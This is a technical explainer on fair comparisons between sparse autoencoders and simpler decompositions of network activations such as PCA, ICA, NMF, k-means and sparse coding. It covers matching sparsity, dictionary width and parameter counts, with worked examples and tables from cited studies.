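# How to compare sparse autoencoders fairly with simpler decompositions of neural network activations

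## What the methods have in common and where they differ

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite each internal state of a larger network as a combination of a few directions from a fixed set. Principal component analysis, clustering and classical sparse coding are older methods that can do the same. The methods are hard to compare because they differ in how many directions they have, how many they use at once and how much computation they need, and because nobody knows the correct decomposition for a real network.

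A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each of its layers computes a vector of d numbers for every token. That vector is the layer's activation on that token. Image networks also have activations, one for each patch of the picture. In Pythia-70M, a small language model often used in this research, d is 512 in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

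Researchers decompose activations because the individual numbers in them are hard to interpret. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position* how this became a research programme. A decade of work had shown that a linear transformation of the activation can recover facts such as a word's part of speech. But a single neuron, meaning one of the activation's d numbers, tends to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. If each direction in a decomposition stood for one thing, the directions would together list what the network represents, possibly including things nobody had thought to look for.

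### The shared equation

Every method considered here approximates an activation x in the same form:

x ≈ Dz + b

D is a matrix with d rows and m columns. Each column is a component, the set of columns is the dictionary, and m is the dictionary's width. The vector z holds m coefficients, one per component, and b is an offset, often the average activation. D and b are the same for every token, while z varies. The number of nonzero entries in z is its L0. The encoder is whatever procedure computes z from x.

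Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, wrote four of the methods as a single minimisation problem. Each method finds the dictionary D and coefficients z that minimise the squared error ‖x − Dz‖², summed over all activations x, under its own constraint. K-means clustering requires exactly one coefficient to be 1 and the rest to be 0. Principal component analysis requires components at right angles to one another, and non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers. An SAE requires the coefficients to be the output of a neural network, with at most K of them nonzero. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, apply the scheme to more methods and state that they "only differ in their constraints". That is true of the equation, but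 in practice the methods also differ in how they are fitted and in how much computation the encoder does on each token, which matters a good deal for a comparison.

### The methods

**Sparse autoencoders.** The encoder of an SAE is one matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts encoder and dictionary together. The earliest SAEs for language models use a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstruction and ‖z‖₁, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute coefficients. A larger λ gives fewer active components and a larger error. The penalty falls on the size of the coefficients as well as on their number, so training shrinks them and the reconstruction suffers. Three later designs avoid this:

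- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models, keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes the rest. It needs no penalty, and k sets L0 directly.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n tokens. L0 is then k only on average. In their experiments some tokens used a single component and others more than 80.
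- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives every component a learned threshold. Values below it become zero, values above it pass unchanged, and the penalty counts active components instead of summing their sizes.

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds orthogonal directions in order of decreasing variance, and the coefficient of each is the projection of the activation onto it. If every activation has to use the same k directions, no other set of k directions gives a lower squared error than the first k principal components (the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem). PCA is also closely related to the SAE. Peng and colleagues note that an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder can do no better than PCA with the same number of components.

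**Independent component analysis (ICA)** looks for directions whose coefficients are statistically independent. FastICA, a common ICA algorithm, first rescales the data with PCA, so k ICA components span the same subspace as the first k principal components. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies these methods to vectors that represent pixels of the Earth's surface, reports that the variance explained by ICA and by PCA agreed to within 0.001. Reconstruction error therefore could not rank the two methods, although their components differed.

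**Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF)** allows no negative numbers in D or z. Components therefore cannot cancel each other out, which tends to produce recognisable parts. The data must also be non-negative, as the output of a ReLU layer is. Other data must be shifted first, and *Decomposing Earth Embeddings* does this by subtracting each dimension's minimum.

**K-means clustering** divides the activations into m clusters and replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster, the centroid. The centroids are the components.

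**Sparse coding** searches for the coefficients z of each activation x instead of computing them with a learned encoder. The search holds the dictionary D fixed and minimises, for example, ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. In *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009) learn the dictionary by alternating between this search and an update of D. The dictionary can have more components than the data has dimensions. They mention 200 components for image patches of 100 pixels, with perhaps 10 used for any one patch.

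Matching pursuit is a greedy form of the search. It starts from the activation, picks the component with the largest inner product, subtracts that component's contribution, and repeats the step on what remains. After T steps, at most T coefficients are nonzero. A TopK encoder chooses all its components at once (*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025), so it cannot adjust its selection when two components account for the same part of the activation.

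**The network's own neurons** are also a decomposition, where D is the identity matrix, b is zero and z equals x. This decomposition needs no extra computation and reconstructs x exactly. Whether its components mean anything depends on the layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) argues that we should expect meaningful neurons only where the architecture singles out the coordinate axes, for instance by applying a ReLU to each coordinate separately. The architecture does not single out any axes in the residual stream.

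### Superposition

PCA and ICA stop at d components. Researchers want more because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that networks represent more features (properties of the input) than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Large networks can represent far more features this way, because the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d. However, reading one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours, which is called interference.

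Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example that can be worked out by hand. Two features f₁ and f₂, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, are stored in a single number h = f₁ − f₂. Estimating f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) fails only when both features are present. This recovers a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 0.95 for p = 0.05. A linear estimate recovers at most 0.5, however rare the features are. So if real networks store features like this, PCA has too few components and the wrong kind of encoder. That real networks do this is still a hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far their own toy results generalise.

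### The differences side by side

| Method | Possible width m | L0 | Sign of coefficients | Encoder | What fitting determines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, ReLU with L1 | any, usually several times d | varies by token; λ steers the average | zero or positive | one matrix multiplication, then ReLU | dictionary, encoder matrix, offsets |
| SAE, TopK | any, usually several times d | k on every token | zero or positive | one matrix multiplication, then selection | dictionary, encoder matrix, offsets |
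| SAE, BatchTopK | any, usually several times d | k on average | zero or positive | one matrix multiplication, then selection (a fixed threshold after training) | dictionary, encoder matrix, offsets, one threshold |
| SAE, JumpReLU | any, usually several times d | varies by token; the penalty steers the average | zero or positive | one matrix multiplication, then thresholds | dictionary, encoder matrix, offsets, a threshold per component |
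| PCA | at most d | all components kept | both | one matrix multiplication | dictionary and mean |
| ICA | at most d | all components kept | both | one matrix multiplication | dictionary and mean |
| NMF | any, usually at most d | varies by token; no direct control | zero or positive | least squares without negative values | dictionary |
| K-means | any, up to the number of activations | 1 | always 1 | search for the nearest centroid | centroids |
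| Sparse coding with matching pursuit | any | at most T | both | T greedy steps per activation | dictionary |
| Neurons | exactly d | close to d; lower after a ReLU | both; zero or positive after a ReLU | none | nothing |

No single setting gives every method the same value in every column of the table. If activations have 512 dimensions, PCA and ICA allow a width of at most 512. An SAE of that width has no more components than there are dimensions, which defeats the purpose of training one. Fixing L0 at 32 as well rules out k-means, which always uses one component, and forces PCA to discard coefficients it would normally keep. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries two ways of choosing what PCA keeps, either the same 64 components for all tokens or the 64 with the largest coefficients on each token. Both versions also keep the first principal component. Even when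 width and L0 are equal, an SAE stores two large matrices where PCA needs one.

The number of features PCA provides depends on whether each principal component counts as one feature or two, since a large positive coefficient may mean something quite different from a large negative one. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) counts each component as two, so it fits m/2 components to obtain m features. *BrainExplore* (2025), a study of brain scans, likewise splits every ICA component into a positive and a negative version, while NMF needs no such split. PCA coefficients take both signs, although Rocchi and colleagues include PCA among the methods they unify and say that the coefficients are non-negative in all of them.

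Which method looks best depends on the measure. Fel and colleagues applied three of the methods to the second-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. PCA had the lowest relative error, 0.54, against 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means. K-means had the largest share of coefficients equal to zero, 0.95, against 0.44 for NMF and none for PCA. K-means also changed least when they refitted it on other subsets of the images, and PCA changed most.

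### Why there is no direct test

Ideally, researchers would check each dictionary against the network's true components. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) treat each activation as a sparse sum of unknown vectors and say that a good dictionary contains a close match for every one of them. For a language model, those vectors stay unknown, if they exist at all, so researchers rely on indirect measures such as reconstruction error, sparsity or benchmark scores.

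Reconstruction quality can be a very poor proxy for how many of the true features a method finds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were active far more often than others. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct width and L0. All four explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Real features may not resemble random directions, so these percentages are weak evidence about language models. They do show that SAEs with the same reconstruction quality can differ greatly in how many true features they recover, even when their width and L0 are correct.

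How useful a stand-in is depends on what one wants to know, and "which method is better" covers at least three separate questions.

The method that compresses activations best is the one with the lowest reconstruction error at a given level of compression, and judging this requires no view about what the components mean. But a method can do perfectly on this measure and still teach us nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active component could reconstruct everything perfectly, by having a component for every possible activation.

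The methods can be compared by how well people can understand the components they give. To test this, a person, or a language model standing in for one, tries to describe a component and predict from the description where it is active. It also matters whether the person knew in advance what to look for. Peng and colleagues accept that simple baselines have often beaten SAEs at detecting a concept named beforehand, but argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody had specified.

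To test whether a method finds what the network itself uses, one has to intervene by changing or removing a component and measuring the effect on the output. A clear description of the component is not enough, because the network may ignore a property that is easy to read from its activations and may rely on one that has no name. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which what helped reconstruct the activations differed from what affected the output. An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations used 593 components around one direction of high variance, while another, whose training also took the network's output into account, used two. When the experimenters replaced the activations along that direction with values from other inputs, on every token after the first, the output barely changed.

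## The same number of active components

Reconstruction error is hard to interpret without L0, the number of components active on each token, because a decomposition that uses more components almost always reconstructs better. Comparisons therefore usually hold L0 equal. Delisle and Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 32, 64 and 128 active components on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. The SAEs left 18%, 15% and 11% of the variance unexplained, respectively, excluding variance along the first principal component.

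PCA has no equivalent of the k in a TopK SAE, so whoever runs the comparison has to decide how many components PCA may use and whether it may use different ones for different tokens.

### PCA with every component active

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) include PCA as a baseline in every chart of *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs. They fit it to 200 million activations and treat each principal component as if it were an SAE component. The encoder is the PCA matrix, the dictionary is its transpose, and the offset is the average activation. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, where d is 2,304, the baseline has about 2,304 nonzero coefficients on every token and reconstructs the activations perfectly. For the SAEs they trained for the benchmark, they set target L0 values between 20 and 640.

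PCA gets a perfect score because any d directions at right angles to each other, including random ones or those of the network's own neurons, reconstruct a d-dimensional vector exactly if all d coefficients are available. The score is therefore no evidence in favour of PCA. An SAE with an L0 of 50 uses 46 times fewer coefficients, so the difference in error mostly reflects the number of coefficients each method uses. The PCA baseline is more useful in tests that themselves limit the number of components, for instance by training a classifier on the one component of each method that best separates two kinds of text.

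### Two ways to limit PCA

Suppose PCA may use k components per token. Fixed PCA keeps the first k principal components for all tokens. Adaptive PCA computes all d coefficients and keeps the k largest on each token, ignoring their signs. Because principal components are at right angles and have length 1, the squared error on a token is the sum of the squares of the coefficients left out:

‖x − x̂‖² = Σ zᵢ², summed over the components i that PCA drops

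Dropping the smallest coefficients therefore gives the lowest error for k principal components, so adaptive PCA never has a higher error than fixed PCA. This is consistent with the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, which applies only when every activation uses the same k directions.

A small example shows the difference. Take four activations in two dimensions, written as their coefficients on the first and second principal components: (6, 1), (−6, −1), (2, −3) and (−2, 3). Their average is zero and the two coefficients are uncorrelated. The squares add up to 80 on the first component and 20 on the second, so the total is 100. With k = 1:

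- Fixed PCA drops the second coefficient everywhere. The squared error is 1 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 20, and the explained variance is 0.80.
- Adaptive PCA keeps 6, −6, −3 and 3. The squared error is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, and the explained variance is 0.90.
- A dictionary with one component along (6, 1) and another along (2, −3) reconstructs all four activations exactly, with one coefficient each. The explained variance is 1.

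Choosing components separately for each activation accounts for the improvement from 0.80 to 0.90, and using better directions, which are not at right angles, accounts for the rest, from 0.90 to 1. An SAE can benefit from both, so comparing it only with fixed PCA cannot show how much its learned dictionary contributes.

Fixed PCA is nevertheless a common choice. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) uses an SAE to limit what fine-tuning can change in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The SAE has 16 active components per image, so the PCA baseline gets 16 components. PCA uses the same 16 for every image, but the SAE's 16 can vary, so the SAE can use many more directions over a whole dataset.

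### How much of the gap adaptive PCA closes

Delisle and Tan ran both versions of PCA on the middle layer of several language models. They gave PCA 64 coefficients and compared it with a TopK SAE that had k = 64 and a width of 4d. They scored only the variance outside the first principal component, because that component is so large in these models that it would hide everything else. The table gives the fraction of that variance left unexplained (FVU). The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE that adaptive PCA closes.

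| Model | d | 64 as a share of d | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | TopK SAE | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 12.5% | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 | 57% |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 8.3% | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 | 45% |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 8.3% | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.151 | 47% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 3.1% | 0.660 | 0.528 | 0.229 | 31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 2.8% | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 | 31% |
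| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 1.8% | 0.522 | 0.435 | 0.210 | 28% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1.6% | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1.6% | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 | 24% |

The SAE has the lowest error in every row, but the size of its lead depends on the baseline. On GPT-2, fixed PCA leaves 3.9 times as much variance unexplained as the SAE, and adaptive PCA 2.6 times as much.

Giving both methods 64 active components slightly favours PCA. PCA uses all of them for the variance that is scored, while the SAE also has to reconstruct the first principal component. The data could favour the SAE, because the scores come from activations it was trained on, but this seems to matter little. On separate test text, the FVU of GPT-2 SAEs was again 0.141, averaged over five training runs.

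Adaptive PCA closes less of the gap as d grows. One likely reason is that it becomes exact when k reaches d, and 64 coefficients are a smaller share of a larger d. However, the SAE's dictionary also grows with d, so we cannot separate the two effects using the table.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* makes a similar comparison at an L0 of about 16. It uses SAEs with 1,024 components on two sets of vectors computed from satellite images, AlphaEarth (64 dimensions) and Tessera (128 dimensions). The figures are explained variance, so higher is better.

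| Method | AlphaEarth | Tessera |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 raw dimensions with the largest variance | 0.325 | 0.124 |
| NMF, 16 components | 0.684 | 0.503 |
| ICA, 16 components | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| Fixed PCA, 16 components | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| Adaptive PCA, 16 of all components | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| SAE, ReLU with L1 | 0.934 | 0.828 |
| SAE, BatchTopK | 0.973 | 0.919 |

On AlphaEarth, the BatchTopK SAE is 0.28 ahead of fixed PCA but only 0.09 ahead of adaptive PCA. Choosing PCA components for each pixel closes 67% of the gap between fixed PCA and the SAE on AlphaEarth, and 50% on Tessera. These shares fit the pattern in the language models, since 16 active components are 25% of AlphaEarth's dimensions and 12.5% of Tessera's. Even an SAE whose dictionary stayed random beat fixed PCA on AlphaEarth.

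ICA and PCA tie because their components span the same subspace, which a short derivation confirms. Let V hold the first k principal components as columns, let Λ be the diagonal matrix of their variances, and let μ be the average. FastICA first computes the rescaled PCA coefficients y = Λ^(−1/2) Vᵀ(x − μ). It then looks for a rotation R that makes the entries of s = Ry as independent as possible. Reversing these steps to reconstruct the activation gives

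x̂ = μ + VΛ^(1/2)Rᵀs = μ + VVᵀ(x − μ)

R cancels because RᵀR is the identity matrix, so the right-hand side is the PCA reconstruction. The tie depends on fitting ICA with exactly k components. If the researchers had fitted all 64 components and kept the 16 largest coefficients for each pixel, the error would have depended on R, and ICA could have differed from adaptive PCA.

NMF could not have won either. It also uses the same 16 components for all pixels, so its reconstructions all lie in a 16-dimensional space. PCA finds the best such space, so NMF can at best match PCA, apart from small differences between the pixels used for fitting and those used for testing.

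### Average L0 and exact L0

Two methods can have the same average L0 even if only one of them can use more components on difficult tokens. Suppose one token has coefficients 5, 4 and 3 on three components at right angles, and another has 2, 1 and 0. With exactly two components per token, the total squared error is 3² = 9. With an average of two, the first token can use three components and the second can use one, which reduces the error to 1² = 1.

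TopK uses the exact limit and BatchTopK the average one. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues at L0 below 100, BatchTopK scored highest and TopK second on a metric based on the network's own loss, which suggests that the freedom to vary the number of components helps. In the satellite comparison above, only the BatchTopK SAE had this freedom, because it had to average about 16 components per pixel while adaptive PCA had to use exactly 16 on each. A closer match would pool the PCA coefficients of n pixels and keep the 16n largest.

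Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, compare exact and average selection by replacing a trained SAE's fixed nonlinear function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, then training the SAE further. The new SAE matches the original's average L0 to within about 2%. When the original is a TopK SAE, it keeps exactly k components on each token, while the number the new SAE keeps varies between tokens.

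Part of any improvement could therefore come from the looser limit. To separate the causes, they repeated the procedure with the new function frozen and trained only the rest of the SAE further. On Pythia-160M, with an L0 of about 160, the error was 0.0130 for the original TopK SAE, 0.0129 for the frozen version and 0.0124 for the fully trained one. The looser limit and the extra training together made little difference in this case.

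The average L0 can also miss its target. An L1 penalty controls L0 only indirectly, and when Delisle and Tan aimed for 64 with ReLU SAEs, they got about 49 on GPT-2 and 74 on Gemma-2-2B. Whether this matters depends on the size of the difference being measured. On GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 64 lowered the FVU of their TopK SAEs by 0.034. At that rate per doubling, having 49 active components instead of 64 would raise an SAE's FVU by roughly 0.013. That is much smaller than the 0.22 gap between the SAE and adaptive PCA, but larger than many differences between SAEs.

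For example, Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on activations without the first principal component, which they stored as a separate coefficient. On GPT-2 this lowered the FVU from 0.1406 to 0.1375, but the new version used one more coefficient than the original, 64 plus the separate one. When they retrained it with 63 plus one, the FVU was 0.1382. The extra coefficient therefore accounted for about a quarter of the improvement on GPT-2, and for about a third on Gemma-2-2B.

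To get closer to the target, Yin and colleagues repeat their training up to three more times with an adjusted target. The satellite study adjusts the L1 penalty during training until the average reaches k.

### Signs and very small values

In the example with four activations, two components were enough because (−6, −1) could use the same direction as (6, 1) with a negative coefficient. An SAE, which normally has no negative coefficients, would need four components for the same result. L0 would be 1 in both cases.

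In general, splitting each signed component into a positive and a negative version doubles the width but leaves L0 unchanged, because no token uses both versions at once. Matching L0 therefore doesn't correct for signs, so any adjustment has to be made to the width. In the GPT-2 comparison above, the SAE has 3,072 components, which is four times PCA's 768 but only twice the 1,536 that PCA has after splitting. L0 also excludes the information needed to record which components are active, which is zero for fixed PCA.

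Another problem is that L0 counts a coefficient of 0.0001 the same as one of 10. PCA coefficients are almost never exactly zero, so PCA has an L0 of about d even on tokens where a few components account for nearly all of the reconstruction.

Some SAEs have the same problem. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a design that carries part of each coefficient over from earlier tokens. About 20 coefficients per token are new, but the carried-over ones raise the total. To test whether these helped reconstruction, the study kept only the K largest coefficients of each method on each token and set the rest to zero. The new design then reconstructed as well as standard SAEs, so the small values had contributed little. Another method, which relies on a dense set of coefficients, lost much of its reconstruction quality. Counting nonzero values would have given both methods a high L0, although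 only the second needed that many coefficients to reconstruct well.

Cutting off small coefficients can also bias the comparison. With principal components, dropping one coefficient leaves the best values of the others unchanged. SAE components overlap, so dropping some coefficients can change the best values of the rest. Recomputing the remaining coefficients would give an equal or lower error.

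### One matched point or the whole frontier

A result at one value of L0 may not hold at another. The alternative is to compare frontiers, meaning the best reconstruction that each method reaches at each L0. A single PCA fit gives the reconstruction for every k, but each point on the SAE frontier usually requires training a new SAE. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, since many of their test scores depend strongly on sparsity.

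The SAEBench baseline is the point on PCA's frontier where k equals d and the error is zero. If an SAE still has some error at an L0 of d, PCA must have caught up with it at a lower L0. The satellite study shows the gap between SAEs and PCA narrowing as L0 rises on three more sets of vectors. The table gives explained variance at a low and a high L0.

| Vectors | d | L0 | SAE | Fixed PCA | Difference |
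|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus-FM | 768 | 16 | 0.874 | 0.676 | 0.198 |
| Copernicus-FM | 768 | 185 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.021 |
| OlmoEarth | 768 | 16 | 0.650 | 0.295 | 0.355 |
| OlmoEarth | 768 | 185 | 0.870 | 0.785 | 0.085 |
| MMEarth | 320 | 18 | 0.641 | 0.355 | 0.286 |
| MMEarth | 320 | 84 | 0.809 | 0.697 | 0.112 |

The SAE leads in every row, but on Copernicus-FM its lead is nine times larger at the low L0 than at the high one. Adaptive PCA would score higher than fixed PCA and might close the remaining difference of 0.021. An L0 of 16 is also a stricter limit for some models than for others. It is a quarter of AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions but only 2% of OlmoEarth's 768, and the SAE's explained variance is 0.97 on AlphaEarth and 0.65 on OlmoEarth. The study therefore recommends first choosing k as a share of d.

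Differences among SAEs also depend on L0. At L0 below 100, Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences in how well seven designs preserved the network's loss, but between 100 and 500 most of them performed about equally. One design, the Matryoshka SAE, requires the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation without the rest. It did best on five of their eight measures, especially at L0 between 40 and 200, but above 200 it was often no better than the others. In an earlier post about the benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) reported that the best L0 for detecting known concepts also varied between layers of the same model.

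The frontiers of two methods sometimes cross, so which one is better depends on the L0 at which they are compared. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tests an SAE that divides its dictionary into groups and uses only a few groups on each token. It compares this design with a TopK SAE by replacing GPT-2's activations with each SAE's reconstructions on biomedical questions and measuring how much of the network's performance is preserved. TopK was slightly ahead at an L0 of 4 or less, and the new design was ahead at 8 or more. The two SAEs were matched on computation, which gave the new design 24,576 components and TopK 768. The crossing point might move if the widths were equal.

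In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, the advantage of the new function grew with L0. For TopK SAEs with 4,096 components on Pythia-160M, it lowered the squared error by 0.6% at an L0 of about 20 and by 13.3% at about 640. A test at a single L0 could therefore have made the benefit look negligible or large, depending on the L0 chosen. Across 51 SAEs for that model, the new function did worse in 11 of 153 comparisons on squared error and two measures of the network's loss, all at L0 of 40 or less. The percentages exaggerate the trend, because the function removed a roughly constant absolute amount of error while the total error shrank as L0 grew.

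A frontier also shows how many active components each method needs to reach a given error. In one of Yin and colleagues' comparisons, the new version needed about half as many active components as a ReLU SAE to reach the same error. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan's SAEs with 32 active components had an FVU of 0.183, about half that of adaptive PCA with 64. The two FVUs were measured on different evaluation data, but the difference is large enough to show that adaptive PCA would need more than twice as many active components to match the SAEs.

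## The same dictionary size and number of parameters

Fixing L0 doesn't limit how many components a method can choose from, and in most comparisons an SAE has many more than PCA. On Gemma-2-2B, PCA can have at most 2,304 components. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs for the same model with 16,384 to 524,288 components, which is 7 to 228 times as many.

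There is no correct width to aim for either. Shi and colleagues note that the experimenter chooses an SAE's width, which need not equal the unknown number of features in the network.

### Making the widths comparable

One remedy is to shrink the SAE to d components, which tests whether its learned directions are better than PCA's when it has no more of them. But this puts the SAE at a disadvantage, because its coefficients cannot be negative. In the earlier example with four activations, an SAE with two components explains at most 0.80 of the variance if the offset stays at the average, so it loses to adaptive PCA. It needs four components to win. A width of 2d is therefore the fairer match for PCA with signed coefficients. Another solution is to allow the SAE negative coefficients. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) includes such a design, which keeps the k coefficients with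 the largest absolute values and preserves their signs.

Alternatively, the simpler method can be k-means or sparse coding, which, unlike PCA, can have more than d components. If either does as well as an SAE of the same width, the SAE's lead over PCA probably came from its number of components, not its learned encoder.

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025) made a comparison of this sort in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*. ITDA builds its dictionary from the network's own activations. It reconstructs each training activation from the current dictionary by matching pursuit, and adds the activation to the dictionary if the error exceeds a threshold. The threshold indirectly determines the dictionary size. One dictionary for Llama 3.1 70B had 17,939 components.

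The ITDA paper compares ITDA with SAEs by cropping the ITDA dictionaries to a fixed size and measuring how well the reconstructions preserve the network's loss. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally did better than ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs, and on Gemma-2-2B it did much worse than the SAEs. Cropping may have worsened ITDA's results. A higher threshold would also have produced a smaller dictionary, but with components selected from more of the training data.

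A third option is to plot the results against width. PCA can be included by selecting k coefficients per token from only the first w principal components, which gives fixed PCA when w equals k and adaptive PCA when w equals d. The GPT-2 results from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* can be plotted this way, with fixed PCA at a width of 64, adaptive PCA at 768 and the SAE at 3,072. Going from adaptive PCA to the SAE changes both the method and the width, so separating the two effects would require an SAE with 768 or 1,536 components.

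### Counting parameters

An SAE has an encoder matrix and a dictionary, each with dm parameters, plus m offsets in the encoder and d in the output. PCA uses only one matrix. The table gives the parameter counts for Gemma-2-2B with m = 16,384.

| Decomposition | Parameters | Count |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, ReLU or TopK | 2dm + m + d | 75,516,160 |
| Dictionary without a learned encoder | dm | 37,748,736 |
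| Full PCA, with the average activation | d² + d | 5,310,720 |
| Fixed PCA with 64 components, with the average | 64d + d | 149,760 |

The SAE has 14 times as many parameters as full PCA. To have the same number, it would need a width of about d/2, or 1,152, which is fewer components than PCA has. A dictionary without an encoder could have 32,768 components for the same number of parameters as the SAE with 16,384. So two methods often can't be matched on both width and number of parameters.

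Parameter counts are useful for judging how much memory a method needs. Leask and colleagues mention that the largest SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have almost 5 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model itself. Parameter counts are less useful for judging how closely a method can fit the data. Principal components must be at right angles and have length 1, so only d(d − 1)/2 of the d² numbers in the PCA matrix can vary freely, about 2.7 million here.

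The parameter count also depends on whether it includes untrained parameters. An SAE with a frozen random dictionary, like the one in the satellite study, still uses all 75.5 million parameters in the example, but training adjusts only 37.8 million of them. A computer can regenerate the rest from a random seed. A comparison of how much methods have learned from the data should leave out the frozen parameters, but a comparison of how much memory they need while running should usually include them.

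The natural parameter count for ITDA's stored activations is dm, even though ITDA never adjusts them by gradient descent. Counting them as zero parameters would be misleading, because ITDA selects activations that the existing dictionary reconstructs badly, so they depend on the data just as trained components do. ITDA also records the text and token that produced each activation. One could store only these labels and recompute the dictionary, but this would require running the network again.

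### The baseline for Gated SAEs

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) had to choose a baseline for the Gated SAE, whose more complicated encoder decides which components are active separately from how large their coefficients are. Using a separate encoder matrix for each decision would add about 50% to the number of parameters. They instead use the same directions for both, with an extra scale and offset for each component. This adds only 2m parameters, or 32,768 in the example above, an increase of 0.04%.

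However, training a Gated SAE takes up to 1.5 times as much computation as training an ordinary SAE of the same width, because each step runs the decoder twice. "Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" therefore compares Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs that have 50% more components, to equalise training compute rather than the number of parameters.

In the running example, a Gated SAE with 16,384 components and 75.5 million parameters would be compared with an ordinary SAE with 24,576 components and 113.3 million parameters. Despite being smaller, Gated SAEs often needed only about half as many active components as ordinary SAEs to preserve the network's loss equally well.

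The paper is inconsistent about these sizes. An appendix gives most ordinary SAEs 131,072 components and Gated SAEs 196,608, the reverse of the sizes in the main text. The appendix is probably wrong, since the caption of the first figure matches the main text. If the appendix is right, the Gated SAEs had the advantage in width, parameters and compute.

Two further experiments in the paper separate the effect of the design from the effect of its parameter count. In one, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the two encoder steps fully separate matrices, which added parameters but made performance slightly worse. In the other, they froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and trained only a new scale and offset for each component. This version had the same width and number of parameters as a Gated SAE but achieved only a small part of the improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning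 better directions.

### Dead and duplicated components

A dictionary's nominal width includes components that may be useless. A dead component is almost never active, and a duplicated component points in nearly the same direction as another.

Choi and colleagues call a component dead if it is active on fewer than one token in a million. They tested language-model SAEs on 20 million tokens, so this means fewer than 20 tokens. To find duplicates, they group the remaining components so that every pair in a group has a cosine similarity above a threshold. They count every component in a group of two or more, and average the counts over thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The usable fraction is then

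1 − (dead components + duplicated components) / m

The table shows their results for GPT-2 at an L0 of about 32, averaged over three training runs. The matching-pursuit SAE uses matching pursuit instead of a one-step encoder. The number of usable components is calculated from their counts.

| Width | Method | Dead | Duplicated | Usable | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (4d) | ReLU SAE | 6 | 161 | 2,905 | 0.87 |
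| 3,072 (4d) | TopK SAE | 0 | 27 | 3,045 | 0.89 |
| 3,072 (4d) | Matching-pursuit SAE | 0 | 517 | 2,555 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 (8d) | ReLU SAE | 845 | 357 | 4,942 | 0.87 |
| 6,144 (8d) | TopK SAE | 0 | 91 | 6,053 | 0.91 |
| 6,144 (8d) | Matching-pursuit SAE | 0 | 1,292 | 4,852 | 0.98 |
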